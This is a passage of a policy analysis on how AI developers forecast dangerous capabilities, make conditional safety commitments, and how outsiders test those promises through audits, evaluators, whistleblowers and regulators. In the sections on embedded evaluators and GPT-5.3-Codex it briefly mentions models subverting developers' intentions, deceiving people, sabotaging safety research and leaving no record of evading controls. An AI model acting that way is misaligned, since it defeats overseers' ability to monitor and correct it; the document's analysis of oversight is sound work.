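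Publicity could make companies less honest internally, because staff might soften worrying estimates, or stop making them, if any could end up in the news. Charnock and colleagues note that confidential reviews can make companies more open. Governments also have their own reasons to want early notice. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that automated AI research could bring major strategic surprises, although experts disagreed about how likely this was.

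Confidential reporting would not be enough by itself. California officials already receive confidential summaries of internal risks, and voters cannot tell whether anyone acts on them. The office that received forecasts could publish a short notice whenever a developer moved its forecast for a dangerous capability to an earlier date, without naming the developer or explaining the cause. Legislators could then question officials in private about the details.

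## What have developers promised to do when dangerous capabilities arrive?

Reporting a forecast gives other people time to prepare, but it doesn't commit the developer to changing its own plans. Some developers have separately promised to add safeguards, hold back a model or stop work if AI reaches a certain level of ability. These promises are called conditional commitments, and one of the oldest is triggered by a forecast.

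In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with too little time for safety. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

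OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chance of building AGI and decide whether the rival was value-aligned. If it gave the rival a 60% chance within two years, the clause requiring OpenAI to give up the race would seem to apply, unless OpenAI put its own chance at 70% and concluded that the rival would not get there first. OpenAI therefore makes every judgement itself, and a slightly different forecast would let it keep competing.

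The clause may soon apply. In March 2025 Amodei was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that powerful AI was two to four years away, and most of that period now falls within the next two years. If OpenAI agreed with him and thought Anthropic was careful and ahead, it would have to consider helping its main competitor.

The clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, so the promise appears to stand. But in a policy agenda published earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles guided its work, beginning with democratisation, and it is unclear how much weight it gives the promise beside these newer principles.

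### The four parts of a conditional commitment

Most later promises have four parts: a capability threshold, which is the ability that triggers the promise; a test for whether an AI system has that ability; a safeguard the company must then have in place; and a consequence, which is what the company will do if the safeguard is missing. If any of these parts is vague, a company may be able to keep its promise without changing its plans.

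OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies all four to AI research automation, which it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have done in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. For example, a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 might take only four weeks.

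OpenAI tests models with automated evaluations, after deciding which scores would suggest that a model had crossed a threshold. It can follow these with slower investigations, some involving outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's top leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

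At the High level of self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires security that meets a stated standard. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, even for a model OpenAI never plans to release. The framework does not specify those safeguards, but OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

That is a strong promise, but critics doubt that the threshold would trigger it in time. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objected that under the speed-based sign, about three years of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to stop. If "several months" means seven, for instance, research at five times the 2024 rate would produce 35 months' worth of progress in that time. The post also said that OpenAI had not defined a generational improvement and that no outsider had evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement.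 A superhuman research agent might trigger the promise earlier, but the framework gives no score for identifying one.

The same post proposed halting when an independent body, using METR's method, finds that AI systems can complete two-month tasks (about 340 working hours) half the time. If the length of task they can complete half the time was about 12 hours in early 2026 and doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimated, systems would reach that point in the second half of 2027. This trigger is much clearer, but METR would first need tests long enough to detect it.

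OpenAI has already had to apply its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which the framework also requires a halt until the company has specified its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached this threshold. The company described the framework as "a guide for identifying progress in capability" and planning a response, which sounds less binding than an instruction to halt. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was its first Critical model.

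In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which it published two weeks before the designation, said only that OpenAI would "evolve" the framework. By then the company had introduced stricter monitoring and paused some of its work, but it already had the model and was still working out its safeguards, a situation the planned update should have prevented.

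### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made similar promises together at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

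METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published safety frameworks as of December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI gave conditions for halting a model's deployment but not its development. That omission matters for AI research automation because a model can speed up a company's research without being released.

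California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but it does not require them to promise a halt.

### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, inspired by the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, which required stronger protections for more capable models. Anthropic promised that if its models improved faster than its protections, it would pause training until the protections caught up.

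Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic normally had to limit the risk from its own models whatever other companies did. But version 2 had already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones, provided that Anthropic admitted how high the overall risk was.

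In early February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of the policy's two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

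### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, the company says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (Anthropic, 2026).

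Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation for models that could automate AI research goes well beyond its own plan. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not use it to cause a catastrophe, that insiders up to the chief executive could not misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic's own plan is mostly to work towards that level of safety by researching better security, keeping and analysing records of all critical development work, testing its models' alignment and publishing the findings.

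Anthropic still promises to delay developing and deploying "highly capable" models in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
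| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | It will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | It makes no firm promise to delay, but would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic has therefore promised least for the situation in which it expects the race to be most dangerous. Its promises also depend on further forecasts about what its competitors will "soon" develop. Neither promise to delay would apply to a model that could help design new biological weapons unless the model also crossed the research threshold, although Anthropic plans to protect such a model against misuse.

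Anthropic released itself from its promise mainly because it objected to pausing alone. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its chance to do safety research on advanced models. It also found that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid. Anthropic admitted that the competitive situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

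In return, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models make its own contribution to that risk small. If it goes ahead largely because of that comparison with rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. It must also publish safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grade its progress toward them.

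These duties could improve public debate, and the old policy had no equally broad assessment of risk. But they do not replace the requirement Anthropic gave up, which was to stop if it honestly found its safeguards inadequate. It can now publish the same finding, explain that its rivals are worse, and continue with its board's approval.

In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The commenter argued that Anthropic could have stated the condition originally if it had always meant its promise to depend on other companies. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the abandoned promise among his complaints about Anthropic. Calvin also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal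 deployment.

Calvin's second complaint matters because California's law requires a company to follow its statutory framework. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles requirements such as California's in separate documents. If so, breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy might not violate that requirement. Amodei replied to Calvin, and Mowshowitz summarised Amodei's defence of both documents as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic had made significant sacrifices for safety, including delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models by months. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but people usually ask for a promise so that they don't have to rely on good intentions.

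### Defining a doubling

Most later amendments are procedural. In April, version 3.1 stated that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it to, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance.

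Anthropic has had more trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

Anthropic measures that doubling in progress, not in researchers' output. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold gain overall. Its progress has doubled only if it makes two years' worth of gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9), in one year. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work.

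In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, that doubling would not count. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

These details could soon decide whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but this was uncertain enough that Anthropic could reasonably decide either way on the same evidence. If it decided that a model had crossed the threshold, it would need an outside review only if the public Risk Report left out important information, and its promises to delay would still depend on its competitors.

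### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have made different promises about models they use internally. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. It requires only the security controls for a model that reaches High in self-improvement alone, although such a model may be doing much of the company's research. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the cybersecurity safeguards in place for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, including internal deployment.

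Google DeepMind's framework sets capability levels for misuse, misalignment and automated AI research. In version 3.0, released in September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for automated AI research. Under its 2025 framework, Meta limits which employees can use a dangerous model and promises to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk. But the framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so a Meta model that automated AI research would not trigger these measures.

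All three companies describe dangers that their models may not yet pose. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" a Critical level, and starts preparing safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to detect models that are approaching one of its levels. Meta starts with catastrophes it wants to prevent and asks whether AI would make them possible. This method can identify a danger early, but doesn't show when it will arrive.

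OpenAI is the most explicit about how it may respond to less careful rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. When OpenAI introduced this clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. The changes divided experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing the framework voluntarily.

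The clause still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a long way. Suppose its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 80%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 85% and remain more protective than the rival. To justify this, it would have to judge that the extra risk was small, which is easier to defend when criminals can already use the rival's model.

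Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta bases its thresholds on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with some dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model would add nothing unique. But the phrase refers to frontier AI in general, which could include the rival's model, and on that reading the rival's release would not excuse Meta.

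| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Misalignment safeguards at High in cybersecurity; safeguards during development at Critical | Safety reviews of large-scale use at the research levels | Limits on staff access; no threshold for AI research |
| Capabilities not yet reached | Forecasts can trigger safeguards | Early-warning tests | Catastrophe scenarios |
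| Effect of a rival's conduct | May relax safeguards on stated conditions | Adoption may depend on others | Unclear |

### When should a company be able to change its promise?

A promise gives the public little assurance if the company can rewrite it at any time. The company has the strongest reason to weaken it just as a valuable model approaches the threshold, which is when the public most needs it to hold.

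On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that level. Anthropic said that criminals were more likely to get round the safeguards of a public model than to steal a copy, and that few employees were capable of theft. The change may have been sound, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had corrected a mistake or lowered a standard it was about to miss.

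The best argument for allowing revisions is that early promises contain errors. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself as a reason for stronger protections, but the company later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. It had also promised a safety margin between its tests and the danger, but its methods could not measure that margin. Keeping these rules would have diverted staff from more serious risks. In its first year, Anthropic also finished one round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval from three months to six. Although the extension looks self-serving, testing thoroughly twice a year may be better than rushing a test every quarter.

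Such errors justify changing a test, but not dropping the consequence. If a company finds that its test for dangerous biology is unreliable, it can write a better one and still promise to stop when a model fails it. With version 3.0, Anthropic changed the consequence. It had a serious argument, since a pause that helped careless rivals could do harm. But it was already obvious in 2023 that AI companies were competing, so this was a weak excuse for withdrawing a promise people had relied on. Changing the policy openly was still better than leaving it in place and breaking it later.

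Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust cannot veto them. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

It would be better for each model to remain under the promises in force when its training began. A company could strengthen its safeguards at any time, but could weaken them only for models it had not started training. If Anthropic had used this rule in May 2025, the old security standard would still have applied to Claude Opus 4. A mistaken test could then bind the company for one model at most, and the company could ask an independent body for an exception if waiting would be dangerous. Companies might relabel an old training run as new, so an outside evaluator would need to check the dates.

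This rule would not remove the pressure from competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers adopt a shared set of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. If the companies also had to agree on any changes, no developer could weaken the thresholds just because its own model was about to reach one.

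## How are developers' promises tested?

To find out whether a developer has kept a promise, an outsider needs to know what would count as breaking it and what the developer did. A shared set of thresholds, like the one OpenAI proposes, could define a breach, but somebody would still have to obtain the evidence. That can be hard, as one of OpenAI's own promises shows.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

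In July 2023 OpenAI started a research team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The team lasted ten months before its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, in April 2026.

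OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. When Leike complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him for his work and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. The parts of their reply that Kahn quoted don't mention the 20%.

It looks like a clear breach, but the wording left OpenAI room to dispute that. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, and count one chip running for a year as a chip-year:

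| Reading of the promise | Chips in the first year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 20,000 chip-years |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% of its chips before disbanding it and still been on schedule, since it had until July 2027 to provide the rest. That defence isn't very convincing, because a company that planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year would hardly have closed the team in the first.

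Other terms were just as loose. "Secured" could mean chips already running or chips OpenAI had only ordered. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work elsewhere in the company. And because "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, that amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. It therefore matters whether the New Yorker's figure is a share of the 2023 total or a later one, although OpenAI would probably have fallen short either way. Even if its capacity had quadrupled by May 2024, 2% of the new total would have been only 8% of the old one.

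A promise that outsiders could test might read:

> In every quarter from October 2023 to September 2027, we will make available to the alignment projects listed below at least 20% of the computing capacity we had in operation on 5 July 2023. We will count chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of each chip. An outside auditor will check the figure, and we will publish it within 30 days. If we fall short, we will make up the difference within two quarters.

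The wording "make available" is deliberate, because a company should not have to waste chips that its researchers can't use. The auditor would also need to check that the listed projects were really about alignment. OpenAI could keep its total number of chips private by publishing only the percentage. Anthropic has since published the share of its research computing that went to safety work in one week of July 2026, so a company can produce such a number.

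### Scoring companies on what they publish

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger set of promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the models' limitations and protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

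The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a company that had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" earned the point if it named such a team and its documents suggested that the team had enough resources or authority. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole group settled any disagreements.

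OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The table gives the results for the six highest-scoring companies.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
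| Protecting weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Labelling AI-made content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
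| **All 30 indicators** | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 67% | 53% |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights because their text and tables are inconsistent about Palantir, a data analysis company. The average is 17% if Palantir scores zero and 23% if it scores 100%.

Small differences between companies, such as OpenAI's lead of one indicator over Anthropic, mean little because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. Two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half of the yes-or-no scores, so agreement on three-quarters is respectable but not high.

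The bigger limitation is that the scores measure published evidence rather than behaviour. A company could guard its weights well and score zero because it kept the details secret. Some companies also earned credit too easily, getting full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because none of their models produced either. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it a point for protecting children, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some abuse.

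OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research even though, according to Kahn's sources, it had denied its main team for that research the computing power it had promised. Wang and colleagues did not use press reports or leaks, and this 20% pledge was not one of the eight commitments. OpenAI failed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, as did every other company except Google and Inflection. The researchers also could not tell which companies had changed their conduct because of the commitments, since some may have published evidence of things they would have done anyway.

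Using only companies' own documents has the advantage of treating them all alike, and each company can raise its score by publishing more. Anthropic already had a web page listing its commitments and what it had done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommended it as a model for other companies.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on eight developers from public sources and a questionnaire, covering 35 indicators in six areas. A panel of outside experts then gave each company a letter grade. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or lower. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence.

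Expert graders can notice that a safety policy is weak, which a yes-or-no indicator might miss. But their grades depend more on their opinions about risk, and they too must rely largely on what companies disclose. That edition also came out before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and before OpenAI's 2026 pauses, so it is a poor guide to how either company behaves now.

### METR's review of a risk report

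An evaluator with access to internal records can catch errors that readers of the published documents cannot see. METR had begun this kind of work at Anthropic before anyone promised to embed evaluators. By March 2026, it had reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). It then examined the first Risk Report under Anthropic's new policy, focusing on the claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

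That claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic asked the employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none thought the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, all of them would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous no. Employees also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, which METR thought might have nudged some of them towards the answer that suited Anthropic.

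Five employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured the employees strongly, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result.

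METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic was wrong to report that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the published report.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own testing and by the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any sign that it had automated a field of research. This is reassuring about the model, but it reflects poorly on Anthropic's reasoning, which will matter more when a future model is closer to the threshold.

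The review had two other weaknesses. First, it appeared on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had. Second, Anthropic could have vetoed it under the terms of this trial arrangement. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and it had let METR announce that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none had appeared. But a company that can suppress a review still has some influence over how critical the reviewer is willing to be.

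METR did the work because Anthropic invited it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August edition.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators in their companies. Working inside the companies would let the evaluators go further than occasional reviews and investigate questions the companies did not think to ask. Both companies have now appointed evaluators, on different terms.

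| Company | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
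| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture | More limited than METR's, at an early stage | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire | What OpenAI decides each assessment needs | Terms vary by agreement |

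METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models would remain off limits. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away.

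The right to discuss redactions has already let METR warn readers how much of its assessment of Anthropic's research speed they had to take on trust.

Faculty's appointment raises a different problem, a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Faculty directly for its work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. Accenture has more to gain from keeping Anthropic satisfied than from a harsh report. But METR and the other non-profits are small, and a large firm could supply many more staff. Companies could resolve the conflict by paying into a common fund that chose and paid the evaluators.

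OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are much easier to test than the 20% pledge, because readers know in advance what Apollo is looking for. The claim about internal use will still be hard to establish, since a model that successfully subverted its controls might have left no record.

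Apollo agreed not to publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but a worried employee's account may never reach the public if no document supports it.

Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had chosen good evaluators but had not met Altman's commitment to give them employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which came after Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz's criticism seems right about the present terms, but OpenAI described this as the first phase and Altman had not set a deadline, so the company could still keep the promise by widening access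 later.

### Employees who speak out

The public would probably never have learned what happened to the 20% pledge if employees had not disclosed it. The people who spoke to Kahn did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it or admitted that such a clause existed. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares and was changing its paperwork.

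A non-disparagement clause can silence former employees even if the company never enforces it, because they cannot know how lenient the company would be. While the clause is in force, the public also hears too many favourable accounts, because only satisfied former employees can speak freely.

Critics have interests too, and someone who works for a rival has a reason to criticize their old employer. Fortune (2025), reporting on a collection of complaints called the OpenAI Files, noted that Leike had left for Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded after leaving OpenAI himself. But five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account of the computing shortage, and the one who questioned the others' account thought the shortage had started earlier than they claimed. Because these sources broadly agree and differ only over details, they are more convincing than one angry resignation would be.

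Embedded evaluators could give employees a safer way to raise concerns, if companies let staff talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni said former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it was committed to embedding external assessors.

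Outsiders cannot settle that dispute without knowing what the employees shared and what the policy allowed. OpenAI may have had good reason to protect some of the material. But whichever side is right, the dismissals will influence the next employee who notices a problem and has to decide whether to tell an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule that lists what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

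California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53. An employee who revealed only that a research team was short of chips might not be protected, even if the developer had broken a public promise to supply them.

### Deceptive statements to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC has often applied this standard to promises. If a company tells customers that it will not share their data and then shares it, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive even though no other law required the company to make it.

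Suppose a developer's sales page says that outside experts test every model for dangerous behaviour before release. A hospital chooses the developer's product partly for that reason, and the developer then releases a model that no outside expert has tested. The FTC would have a fairly strong case. Its case over OpenAI's 20% pledge would be weaker, because few people chose ChatGPT because of OpenAI's research budget. Its case over most capability forecasts would also be weaker, unless a company used them to sell something.

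On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). ABC News had asked both companies for comment, but the report included no reply from either. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

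In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The day before Engadget's report, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that it had violated consumer protection laws.

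In an investigation, the FTC can demand internal records that neither Wang and colleagues nor a journalist could. The main weakness is that its general powers usually don't allow it to fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. A developer might therefore face a large penalty only after its second broken promise. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

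### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 tests developers' promises more directly, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule within weeks of the law taking effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

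According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act independently over long periods. It did not think the model had that ability.

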